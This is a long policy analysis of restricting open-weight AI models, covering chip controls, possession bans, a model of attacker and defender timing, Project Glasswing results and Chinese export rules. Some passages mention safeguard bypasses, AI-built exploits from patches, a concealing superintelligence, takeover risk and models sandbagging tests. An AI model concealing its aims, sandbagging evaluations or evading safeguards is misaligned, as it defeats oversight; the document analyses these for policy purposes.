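Copyright is the closest of these comparisons. Enforcement has never removed pirated films from the internet, but most people now pay to watch films legally because it is easier. Each gun has to be manufactured, and the police can confiscate it, but anyone can copy a model and keep a spare. Child abuse images have no lawful use, so a website can delete them without harming anyone's business, whereas deleting a model that thousands of companies use for programming would harm those companies.

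MacCarthy exaggerates how much attackers depend on American companies, since they can run K3 privately on $40,000 worth of desktop computers. Peng treats downloading a model as the whole task. A person who downloads K3 in an afternoon still has to find somewhere to run it, and a ban would make that slower, more expensive and more likely to attract attention.

MacCarthy and Peng can both be right because MacCarthy is counting all users and Peng is counting attackers. Suppose 100,000 people use a model and 20 of them plan serious attacks. A ban that stops 99% of the lawful users and half of the attackers would end almost all use of the model, as MacCarthy expects. But about 99,000 lawful users would lose a useful tool, and ten attackers would still have the model, as Peng would point out.

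How much those ten matter depends on what they want to do. Much cybercrime comes from opportunists who choose whatever is cheap and easy, so stopping half of them could prevent a lot of damage. If one of the remaining ten can start a pandemic, the ban has reduced the risk of a catastrophe, but much of that risk remains. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that a rule nobody can properly enforce may be worse than none, because it creates an illusion of oversight and burdens people who comply while others ignore it. Their warning applies most if a government treats the ban as its main protection against skilled and patient attackers.

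### Use that moves out of sight

In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Vinicius Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues that restrictions could make dangerous use harder to see. If people lose legal access and have no good alternative, Gomes expects some to obtain models through informal channels and others to turn to providers outside Western regulation. When a hosting company's customer moves to a private machine, investigators lose the host's records. They would also lose public download counts, which give some idea of which models people use.

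As evidence, Gomes describes how buyers responded to American chip controls. In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that had used false shipping papers to smuggle at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. At around $30,000 each, that is more than 5,000 chips, enough to run several hundred copies of K3.

The evidence is indirect. People smuggle chips, and office workers disobey rules they dislike, but no large country has yet banned a widely used open-weight model, so nobody has measured how many users would continue in secret. A ban would probably reduce total use, possibly by a lot, though police could end up knowing about a smaller share of the use that remained.

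Gomes thinks restrictions would lead fewer people to use the weights secretly if they came with an attractive legal alternative, such as subsidised access to models on monitored cloud servers. A researcher with a legitimate project would then have little reason to break the law. Gomes accepts that people who wanted to avoid monitoring would still go elsewhere.

### Checks built into chips

Gomes prefers to let people share weights widely and instead put controls in the chips that run them, because software is easy to copy. This would require only a few companies to cooperate. Nvidia holds 80% to 95% of the market for designing AI chips, according to Curl and Rozenshtein, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced chips.

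One design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), would put a second processor next to the main one inside a tamper-proof case. The second processor would check how the owner used the chip and could enforce rules. Many chips could combine their records into one statement without revealing a company's data or methods. The statement could show, for example, that the company had trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing.

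*The Open-Weight Paradox* proposes three initial rules. Chips would produce a signed record of every training run above a set size. The most capable models would be tied to registered chips to prevent unauthorised copies. Chips would report at regular intervals, and one that missed a report would lose some of its capability but not shut down immediately. A military base or factory with no internet connection could use a licence stored on the chip and renewed periodically.

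Governments would learn more about training under these rules, but the rules would not stop someone from running K3. A developer can tie a model to particular chips if it keeps the weights encrypted, but published weights are an ordinary file that runs on any suitable machine. To block K3, chips would have to run only models with an official signature, as games consoles run only approved games. Students and researchers would then need approval for each model they built. Gomes also considers limiting how much computing a chip may do without verification, but a limit low enough to stop eight chips from running K3 would also stop many small companies.

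Older chips would have few or none of these checks and would keep working for years. Gomes compares the transition to the removal of lead from petrol, which also took years but succeeded. The comparison works for training, because the newest models need thousands of modern chips and old ones gradually become a smaller share of the total. It works less well for running a finished model. Each old car that left the road reduced pollution a little, but an attacker needs only eight or sixteen old chips, however small their share of the world's supply.

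Existing processor security features cannot yet stop people from running published frontier models. Many processors have a protected area that can prove which program is running inside it, but most of these areas are on general-purpose processors, which in one test ran language models about twelve times slower than graphics chips. These processors can handle small models but not frontier ones.

Officials could also abuse the power to control chips remotely. Gomes cites warnings that governments could shut down research or commercial activity they found inconvenient, and that even allied countries might refuse to buy chips that a foreign government could switch off. Gomes would require several parties to approve any shutdown, record every action in a log that nobody can secretly change, and let the rules expire unless lawmakers renewed them. These precautions would make abuse harder in a country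 with independent courts, but governments elsewhere might ignore them.

### Policing possession

A ban on possession is the only measure that would apply to people who already have the weights on their own machines. It would make many of them offenders as soon as it took effect, so lawmakers would have to set a deadline for deleting the files. Officials could collect and count banned guns, but they could not confirm that someone who deleted a model had kept no other copy.

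To find those copies, the state would have to look inside private computers. It could require operating systems to scan every drive and report suspicious files. In 2021 Apple announced a much more limited plan to compare photos being uploaded to its cloud service with fingerprints of known child abuse images. Security researchers warned that governments could make Apple search for other things, and the company dropped the plan in 2022. Scanning for weights would be even harder, because fingerprints miss altered copies and a scanner can't read encrypted files.

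Even an accurate scanner would flag many innocent people. Suppose a country has 100 million computers and 10,000 of them hold a banned model. A scanner that finds 99% of the real copies and wrongly flags one innocent computer in a thousand would flag 9,900 computers correctly and about 100,000 by mistake. Police would search someone's private files in each investigation, and more than nine in ten investigations would find no banned model.

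Officials could look for signs outside the computer instead. Internet providers could report very large downloads, but people also download games and back up videos, and a private network connection hides what the file is. Electricity companies could report unusual consumption, and American police have used electricity records to look for indoor cannabis farms. A server with eight B200 chips can draw about 14 kilowatts, as much as eleven or twelve average American homes, but an electric car charger can draw a similar amount for a few hours, and four desktop computers running K3 would add little to the bill.

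Requiring a licence to own the hardware would be less intrusive than searching for files. Sellers would record who bought any machine able to hold a frontier model, and inspectors could visit the owners. Today this would mostly affect companies, universities and a few wealthy enthusiasts. But if a model with K3's abilities fitted on one gaming card, millions of households would need a licence.

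## Does withholding a model help defenders or attackers?

A restriction improves security only if it delays attackers more than defenders. If it holds up a hospital's security team for a year and a ransomware gang for a month, the hospital is less safe. The companies that signed the July 2026 open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* think restrictions tend to work this way. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open models let many teams find and repair flaws. Axios quotes Nvidia as also arguing that defenders must be able to run and adapt these models on their own systems, because speed matters most during an attack.

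Dario Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In his reply, published by Anthropic, he worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a pandemic virus into a weapon using widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up the introduction of COVID-19 vaccines, as an example of such a defence.

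Both sides could be right about different dangers. A software company can write a fix in days and send it to millions of computers, so better tools help it almost immediately. A vaccine needs trials, factories and people to give the injections, and wider access to a model speeds up only part of that work.

### Who finds a substitute first

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the dispute mathematically. It follows two groups that lose access when a developer withholds an AI model: skilled attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, and ordinary defenders, such as small companies, hospitals and the volunteers who maintain free software. Members of either group may eventually find an adequate substitute, meaning an AI model good enough for their task. They might steal the weights, distil a hosted model, buy access through an intermediary or download a rival's model.

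Nobody knows in advance when attackers or defenders will find a substitute for a withheld model, so Commey treats the waiting time as random. Skilled attackers find one at a constant rate λ_S and defenders at a constant rate λ_D, and the average wait is 1/λ years. The rates for separate routes add up, so an attacker with a rate of 0.2 a year for theft, 0.3 for distillation and 0.45 for a rival's release has a total rate of 0.95, which is Commey's baseline for skilled attackers. The baseline for defenders is 0.70, so the average wait is about 1.05 years for skilled attackers and 1.43 years for defenders. Commey chose both baseline rates for illustration and did not measure them.

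On average, withholding gives attackers more time with the capability than it gives defenders if and only if λ_S is greater than λ_D. At the baseline rates, a defender would still find a substitute before an attacker about 42% of the time.

Publishing the weights gives everyone access immediately, but it adds nothing for people who would have had a substitute by then anyway. If q is the usefulness of the model to a group, then by time t publication has raised the group's expected capability by:

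gain from release = q × e^(−λt)

| Group | Rate per year | Chance of a substitute within a year | Gain from release after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39q |
| Ordinary defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50q |
| Casual attackers | Close to 0 | Close to 0 | Nearly q |

Release therefore helps defenders more than it helps skilled attackers, provided the AI model is equally useful to both. In Commey's baseline, the AI model is somewhat more useful to attackers (1.10) than to defenders (0.95). With those values, release helps attackers more for about the first seven months and defenders more after that.

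Other rates reverse the result. If attackers found substitutes at a rate of 0.2 a year and defenders at 1.5, release would add 3.7 times as much to the attackers as to the defenders after a year. A provider would change the rates in this way if it quickly approved most defenders for hosted access and kept attackers out.

Commey also assumes that defenders and attackers find their substitutes independently, which is often unrealistic. Anyone could download GLM-5.2 from the day Z.ai published it, 13 June 2026. When the substitute is a public model, any remaining gap depends on who has the hardware, staff and legal permission to use it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for running Kimi K3, so a small hospital may be unable to use the model even after downloading the weights.

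### Why faster attackers do not settle the matter

Casual attackers gain most from release because they have few other ways to get a comparable model. If a unit of capability did as much harm when used by either kind of attacker as it did good when used by defenders, release would add 0.50 units of good and 1.39 units of harm after a year. If casual attackers were only a tenth as harmful, the harm would fall to 0.49, almost equal to the good. The answer depends heavily on how many casual attackers there are and what they would do, and nobody has measured either.

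Commey then subtracts a one-time penalty for irreversible loss, because a developer cannot recall published weights. The baseline penalty, in arbitrary units, is 0.38 for a release with safeguards, 0.52 for one with minimal safeguards, and zero for a model whose weights the provider keeps. The zero is generous to closed providers, since hackers could break into one or a failure could cut off all its customers at once. Commey also tests higher values. The equations don't determine how bad a catastrophe would be, so someone who expects a pandemic and someone who expects a few more thefts would enter different penalties and could get opposite recommendations.

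The faster skilled attackers would find a substitute anyway, the less harm a release adds. In a simplified version of the model there can be one rate at which release and controlled access are equally good:

λ_S* = ρθ / (1 − θ)

ρ is the discount rate for future harms and benefits, 0.35 a year at baseline. θ is a ratio. Its numerator is how much worse release would be than withholding if skilled attackers could never find a substitute, and its denominator is all the harm those attackers would do if they had the capability from the start.

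If θ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.35 a year, so release is better when skilled attackers would otherwise wait less than about 2.9 years on average for a substitute. If θ is 0.9, release is better only when that average wait is less than about four months. Misuse by casual attackers and irreversible loss both raise θ. Once θ reaches 1, no threshold exists and withholding is better however quickly skilled attackers find a substitute. If the benefits of openness are large enough to make θ zero or negative, release is always better.

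For the full comparison, Commey ran the model with 2,048 combinations of values for 13 assumptions and recorded which of four policies performed best in each. A second run used wider ranges for the same assumptions.

| Policy | When it tends to be best | Main ranges | Wider ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | Severe casual misuse, and skilled attackers slow to find substitutes | 18.3% | 32.3% |
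| Early access for selected defenders, then release | Fairly high casual misuse, but large benefits from eventual release | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Immediate release with safeguards | Moderate casual misuse | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Immediate release with minimal safeguards | Very little casual misuse | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations of assumptions, not the probability that a policy is right. The share for controlled access rose from 18% to 32% only because Commey allowed more extreme values. The assumed benefits of openness affected the ranking at least as much as the attackers' speed did.

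The good result for safeguards may be too optimistic. Commey accepts that experts can remove them but assumes in the baseline case that they still prevent 62% of casual misuse. A few lines of text were enough to bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks it was set, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. If default safeguards stop few casual attackers, the case for publishing models with them is weaker.

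A developer can also give defenders a model they control without publishing it. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in of July 2026, it had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and hosted models refused to help. It ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines instead, which also kept sensitive evidence inside the company. Commey suggests that operators of critical systems could keep a vetted, unpublished model for such emergencies, or that providers could offer identified responders an emergency mode with fewer refusals.

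### When early access gives defenders a head start

A developer can try to favour defenders by giving the model to selected ones before publishing it. Commey points out that these defenders gain an exclusive head start only if their protection is in place before the public release and before attackers find a substitute for the model. Attackers can use a flaw until someone has fixed it and users have installed the fix, so defenders need to do more than find it.

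If selected defenders finish at an average rate of μ a year and the developer publishes after τ years, the chance that they finish in time is:

chance of success = μ / (μ + λ_S) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ_S)τ))

At Commey's baseline of μ = 2.5, defenders take nearly five months on average. Withholding the model for two weeks succeeds about 9% of the time, for three months 42% and for a year 70%. Even if the developer never publishes it, the success rate cannot exceed 72%, because some attackers find a substitute first.

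Z.ai specifically trained GLM-5.3 to find software flaws and limited access to it for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary limit with the policies of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models best at hacking. Two weeks may be enough to test a model's safeguards or repair a few urgent flaws, but it is very little time to secure many systems.

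The formula also helps assess Amodei's worry about biology. If a defence takes three years on average and attackers find a substitute at the baseline rate, even an unlimited window gives defenders only a 26% chance of finishing first. Early access would still help with quicker measures, such as better screening of DNA orders, but it could not be the main protection against a new virus.

### What defenders did with Claude Mythos Preview

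On 7 April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, the largest trial of early access. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 partners that build or maintain important software, but withheld it from the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the aim was to give defenders a head start, though some analysts dismissed such limited releases as marketing.

Organisations with their own engineers acted quickly. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* reports that Mozilla made 423 security fixes in April, about as many as in the previous 14 months combined. Cloudflare, which runs network services for many websites, found 2,000 bugs in its most important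 systems, 400 of them serious.

Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how the models also tried and failed to get round some of the browser's older layers of protection. After outside researchers repeatedly escaped one layer by the same method, Mozilla had changed the browser's design to block that method instead of repairing each bug. Such a change can protect users against undiscovered flaws.

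Free software maintained by volunteers improved much more slowly. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities and maintainers had patched 97 (Coopersmith 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*). By 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 and maintainers had patched 629 (Anthropic 2026). Claude models had by then flagged almost 38,000 possible flaws, most of which nobody had checked.

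More than five months after 22 May, maintainers had repaired fewer than 40% of the flaws Anthropic had reported by that date, even if all 629 patches were for those flaws. That implies a repair rate of roughly 1.1 a year, less than half Commey's baseline assumption of 2.5. At the slower rate, a seven-month window succeeds 37% of the time instead of 63%. The true rate may be somewhat higher, because some maintainers repair flaws without announcing it and some reports are false alarms.

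Anthropic says a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably leaves out the many flaws that nobody has patched. The main bottleneck was a shortage of people to check reports and write patches, and several maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Business customers using a weaker, generally available Claude model patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. Broad access to a good model can therefore help defenders more than exclusive access to the best one, if they have staff to act on the results. Anthropic later widened the programme and began to shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and distributing the patches.

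Some security specialists doubt that Project Glasswing achieved as much as Anthropic suggests. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) complains that maintainers had patched almost nothing and that Anthropic refused to release details. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) checked the company's public records after nearly five months. The dashboard listed 421 patched findings, but the detailed ledger listed only 202. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as serious and the maintainers 51.3%. Garrity still considers AI very useful for finding flaws. The number of patches measures the programme's success better than the number of findings, and by that measure it has helped a few large products a great deal and most small projects little.

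Patches can also help attackers, because a published patch shows where the flaw was. In tests by Anthropic, Mythos Preview turned 8 of 18 recent Firefox patches into working attacks on unpatched browsers. An open-weight model can now do similar work. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 built attacks for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from patches that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. Defenders who use AI to find flaws faster must therefore also deliver patches faster, or they will give attackers more flaws to exploit. The think tank IAPS fears, in *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, that defenders will fall behind because attackers have stronger incentives to automate and fewer obstacles.

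### How long the head start lasted

Whether withholding a model helps defenders or attackers depends on what counts as an adequate substitute for it. On 30 April, just over three weeks after the launch, AISI reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was comparable to Mythos Preview at hacking. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack, in two of ten attempts, and Mythos Preview completed it in three. Willison (2026) noted that GPT-5.5, unlike Mythos Preview, was already generally available. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the head start was disappearing faster than expected. AISI later reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in three, so Glasswing's partners may have regained some of their lead.

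GPT-5.5 was a closed model, so an attacker still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards and monitoring. From June, attackers could avoid both by using the open-weight GLM-5.2. Sivesind (2026), in *Alert*, reports tests in which GLM-5.2 roughly matched Mythos at finding vulnerabilities in code. But it was a poor substitute for Mythos when carrying out a whole attack. In July, Kimi K3 could occasionally carry out a whole attack, and by November K3.1 Pro was about as good at this as the newer Mythos 5.

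Defenders therefore had a head start of about three weeks over attackers who could misuse a hosted model. Their head start over attackers who needed to run a model privately was about two months for finding flaws and three to seven months for complete attacks. Large vendors fixed many products in that time, but most reported flaws in free software remained unfixed.

Other defenders had to wait for access. Saxe, a security researcher, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that defenders had been denied the strongest model just as attackers gained a nearly comparable one that they could use unseen. Uren (2026) agrees in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that powerful hacking tools could no longer be limited to well-meaning users. Both arguments are strongest for finding flaws, the task at which GLM-5.2 came closest to Mythos. They do not show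 that early access was useless, since Mozilla had shipped hundreds of repairs before GLM-5.2 existed.

### Months of warning

Scott Alexander estimates in Astral Codex Ten that closed models are about six months ahead of open ones, and he thinks this gap gives society some protection even if no government restricts publication. If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, its developer can warn others and help prepare a defence before an open-weight model catches up. The best defensive systems would also remain more capable than the open models they faced.

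Six months is longer than the average gap Epoch AI found in general ability, but within the range AISI found for hacking. AISI also describes the gap as time to prepare. Six months' warning is useful only if the developer notices the ability and tells people who can act on it. Mozilla could do a lot in that time, but a vaccine manufacturer would probably still be in the middle of its trials.

Alexander applies the argument mainly to AI systems that might turn against people, and assumes that developers will have their closed models under control by then. The argument is much weaker without that assumption. Alexander also expects a hostile superintelligence to hide its intentions until it could strike successfully. Testing a closed model can show that it is able to break into networks, but may not show what it would do when nobody is testing it, so six months of access to a model that conceals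 its aims might give no warning.

Alexander relies more on governments reacting to the first small disaster when the danger is deliberate misuse, and would press for action in advance only against dangers such as an AI takeover, where reacting afterwards would be too late. But a government that banned open weights after an attack could not withdraw the model the attackers had used.

### Expected deaths and the benefits of openness

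In 2025, Anthropic said it could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons. Soon afterwards, a post on the forum LessWrong, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, estimated that publishing the weights of models with that ability would cause about 100,000 additional deaths a year. This figure is an average over many possible futures, most of which include no attack with such weapons.

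The estimate multiplies a small probability by a very large death toll. The author puts deaths from COVID-19 at around 30 million and thinks open weights would raise the yearly chance of a comparable pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. Reaching 100,000 would require an increase of about 0.33 points, or the inclusion of pandemics worse than COVID-19. The author stresses the uncertainty, especially about how many even slightly competent bioterrorists there are. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found no statistically clear benefit for novices using mid-2025 models, which suggests that models of that period may not have had the ability the estimate assumes.

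At $1 million to $10 million per life, the deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that publishing weights, rather than offering the same model through a hosted service, brings ordinary economic benefits that large, and would consider publication harmful on those grounds alone.

The author nevertheless thinks publication would probably prevent more deaths than it caused, because it could reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Outside researchers could examine and retrain powerful models, and the public would see what AI could do. The author puts the chance of a takeover at roughly 30% and expects AI to kill perhaps 20% of people, averaged across all outcomes. In a population of about 8 billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. Publication would offset 100,000 deaths if it reduced that number by one part in 16,000.

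An effect that small is almost impossible to measure, and open weights could just as easily increase the risk. If they helped more groups build dangerous AI and raised the risk of takeover by one part in 16,000, the expected deaths would double instead of cancelling out. One commenter mentions North Korea, which probably cannot build a frontier model from scratch but might be able to retrain one for dangerous purposes. Another found little sign that safety researchers were using DeepSeek's largest models. They mostly used much smaller ones, which suggests that a developer could provide much of the research benefit without publishing its strongest weights.

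The author does not campaign for publishing the weights, because of the expected deaths, but thinks people worried mainly about takeover should not campaign against it either. In the author's view, developers should at least filter virology data out of the training text, which might reduce the risk by a factor of two or three, and support stricter checks on DNA orders, which could remove most of the risk from models at this level of ability. The case for publishing would be much weaker if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. The author would probably consider open weights harmful once models could make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, survive and copy themselves without human help, or significantly speed up the development of new biological weapons.

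## Could restriction work if other countries keep publishing weights?

A government can delay a dangerous model only if its laws bind the developer. American law binds Amazon and Meta, but Chinese companies publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is ahead of the leading American one, Amazon's Ergo. Kimi would still have been the strongest model anyone could download if Congress had stopped Amazon from publishing Ergo. If China had withheld its companies' weights, the best model available to the public would have been Ergo or something close to it, a setback of up to 84 days by Raschka's measure.

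An American ban would mostly change who publishes open-weight models. It would change what people can download only if an American company wanted to release a model stronger than the best Chinese open-weight one. In that case, the ban would protect the lead that closed models have over open ones. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already keep their strongest models closed, though no law requires it.

### Would a ban hand users to Chinese companies?

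Opponents of restriction argue that an American ban would also do harm. According to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, a ban would probably not slow Chinese progress but would send users worldwide to Chinese models. Most governments, universities and start-ups cannot afford to build a frontier model, so they adapt a published one. Brookings also treats open weights as a matter of American leadership.

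Many of these users have already chosen Chinese models, which accounted for 41% of downloads from Hugging Face over a year. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, according to Lawfare. Both figures probably overstate Chinese influence. Someone can download a model and never use it, as Just Security acknowledges, and OpenRouter's data excludes the traffic of companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

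The effect of a ban would depend on which models it covered. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China. Of the 40 language model projects that disclose their method, 23 build at least partly on an existing open-weight model. A ban on all American open weights would leave those governments with few alternatives to Chinese models. But Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo from a June 2026 workshop, finds that the governments behind such projects tend to want cheap models that work in local languages. A ban confined to models with a proven dangerous ability would leave American companies free to supply most of these projects.

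Users can also switch back to American models. Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, points out that a country can keep a downloaded model forever, so the supplier's power comes from controlling the next release. Sharma considers the dependence shallow for now, because a ministry could retrain an American model within months, but expects it to deepen as more engineers work with Chinese models and more tools are built for them.

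*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) makes the most direct safety argument for American open-weight releases. Hedlin thinks American laboratories are better placed to develop safeguards that users cannot easily remove, and could spread them through their own releases or share them with China, as the United States once shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Hedlin proposes that the government commit in advance to paying American developers tens of billions of dollars when they deliver open-weight models that meet set standards of performance and safety.

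Such standards could require developers to filter their training data, which might help against biological weapons but would do little about hacking. An attacker would also pick the most useful model available, even if the US government had funded many safer ones.

### China's own restrictions

The case for an American ban would be stronger if China were about to impose one too. In July 2026 the Chinese government appeared to be considering a ban. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) recounts a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. One option was to bar public release. Nine days after the report, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but also called for monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI secure.

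Beijing has reasons both to keep publishing weights and to restrict them. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, credits open weights and low prices with speeding up the adoption of Chinese AI abroad. Companies reportedly told regulators that tighter controls would make it harder for them to compete, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. But a hacker can use a Chinese model to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one, and the government also has to consider whether it is giving away technology that rivals could use.

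On 16 October, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft revision of the country's list of controlled technologies that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026), a state-media account, reports that exporters could not transfer the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, or of agents that serve national defence, core government work or critical information systems. Companies could export technologies on a second, "restricted" list if they followed the rules. *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (DIGITIMES, 2026) describes the draft as aimed at the leading models.

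The ministry says open-source exports would go through simplified licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Technology already made public through an open-source release or an academic paper would be exempt. Access through apps, websites and APIs would also be exempt, even if the model contains restricted technology. By contrast, American officials controlled foreign access to two hosted models in June.

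| | Foreign use of a hosted model | First publication of new weights | Weights already public |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, June 2026 | Licence needed for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | No licence needed | No licence needed |
| China's draft, October 2026 | No licence needed | Simplified licence if the model contains restricted technology | No licence needed |

The Chinese draft suits the problem better, because an official would see a model before its weights became public. But an export licence protects the exporting country, so a Chinese official might block a harmless model because it revealed a valuable training method, and approve one that was dangerous mainly to foreigners. The ministry did say it wanted to prevent misuse, citing systems that can write and modify malicious software by themselves.

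Observers disagreed about what the draft meant. In *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, an October commentary for the Washington think tank CNAS, Vivek Chilukuri saw a possible shift away from Beijing's long support for open weights. Two weeks before the draft, Fedasiuk (2026) had predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models would not stay freely downloadable. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argued that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply but was not doing so.

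Events so far support the last reading. Exporters have had to register certain transfers since the day the draft appeared. On 22 October an account linked to state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). In November Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matches Claude Mythos 5 at hacking, so any checks China now applies did not prevent its release.

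Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that observers have expected a Chinese crackdown on open-weight models since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, but the releases have continued. However, officials now have a procedure they could tighten quickly, and a company might struggle to escape it by moving abroad. A July brief by the think tank FDD (2026) reports that Chinese authorities were investigating Manus, a start-up connected to Meta, for possible export control violations over its efforts to leave the country.

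### Chip controls

If the United States cannot forbid a Chinese release, it can try to make the next model harder to build. It has restricted Chinese access to advanced chips since 2022, and people still disagree about whether this has worked. Lawfare argues that three years of tightening controls opened no lasting gap, and that the gap narrowed. The Reuters report carried by AsiaOne says the controls have helped keep Anthropic and OpenAI ahead.

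The two claims are compatible. The gap might have narrowed faster without the controls, and nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited chips. The controls may also have encouraged lasting improvements in Chinese chipmaking and model efficiency. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) found that the controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and suggested that scarcity pushed developers towards more efficient methods, which they then published. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it is a correlation and Hugging Face has an interest in open models, which it hosts.

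The November rule applies to overseas data centres, which Chinese laboratories had used to train on Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

A rough calculation shows what that would gain. If closed models improve steadily between open-weight releases:

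average lag = lag on release day + half the time between releases

Suppose Moonshot publishes a model every six months and each one starts three months behind. The lag then averages six months and reaches nine just before the next release. If Moonshot published once a year instead, the average would rise to nine months and the peak to fifteen. Both would rise more if the chip shortage also made each new model weaker, and less if Z.ai, DeepSeek or Amazon published something better in the meantime.

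Three more months would help a company that repairs its software as quickly as Mozilla, but would make little difference to the volunteers who maintain free software.

Chip controls can also encourage a company such as Moonshot to publish its weights, because other firms' data centres can then meet demand it cannot serve itself. Sharma reports that Moonshot's revenue from paid access still tripled after it released K3. A Chinese laboratory with plenty of chips might sell hosted access and keep its best model closed, as OpenAI does. The controls probably delay strong Chinese models, but may make their developers more willing to publish them.

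### Curbs on distillation

A laboratory short of chips can avoid some of the work of developing a model by distilling a stronger one, which means training on its outputs. American officials accused Moonshot of doing this when they threatened it with sanctions in July. Providers can also act against distillation themselves by checking customers' identities and closing accounts that send suspicious numbers of requests.

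It is hard to measure how much this slows Chinese developers, because outsiders cannot see what a model was trained on. The threat did not stop Moonshot from releasing K3.1 Pro within four months of the accusation, though the company may have collected its data before then. Distillation may explain only part of K3's success, since K3 beat Fable 5 at web programming. Distillation would be difficult to stop completely as long as millions of customers can buy the same outputs, because some of them could resell what they buy.

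Curbs on distillation at least penalise a company for how it built a model, without limiting what others may publish. Closed laboratories can also permit distillation, and Hedlin suggests that the leading ones consider selling the rights to American open-weight developers. That might help companies such as Amazon catch up with Moonshot, but it would also bring open-weight models closer to the frontier and give defenders less warning.

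### What an agreement would need

Rules on chips and distillation can only delay a foreign release. To prevent one, the United States would need the agreement of the developer's home country, which for now mostly means China. Of the significant AI models developed in 2025, 59 came from the United States, 35 from China and one each from France and Britain, according to a count cited by Hedlin. An agreement between the US and Chinese governments could therefore cover nearly every significant model, at least until training becomes cheap enough for other countries.

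The two governments would first have to agree on which models were too dangerous to publish. Hacking is the most promising place to start, because both have named it as a danger and testers can measure it. A fixed test, such as whether a model can complete a certain simulated network attack, would work better than a rule about the highest-ranked models. The highest-ranked model may not be dangerous, and a dangerous model drops down the ranking when stronger ones appear. The Wire China warns that an open model that passes a badly drawn threshold will spread around the world anyway.

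Each government would also want to know that the other was testing its companies' models honestly, since a developer could train a model to do badly on a known test, or a ministry could ignore the result. Neither side is likely to hand over unpublished weights, but foreign observers might run their own tests remotely on the developer's servers. The developer would still have to prove that it later published the model they tested, which it could do by giving them a digital fingerprint of the file in advance.

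If Moonshot released a forbidden model, American officials would soon know and could let their own companies do the same. That threat might deter China from approving a release openly, but it would be less useful if a government blamed a leak or a hacker.

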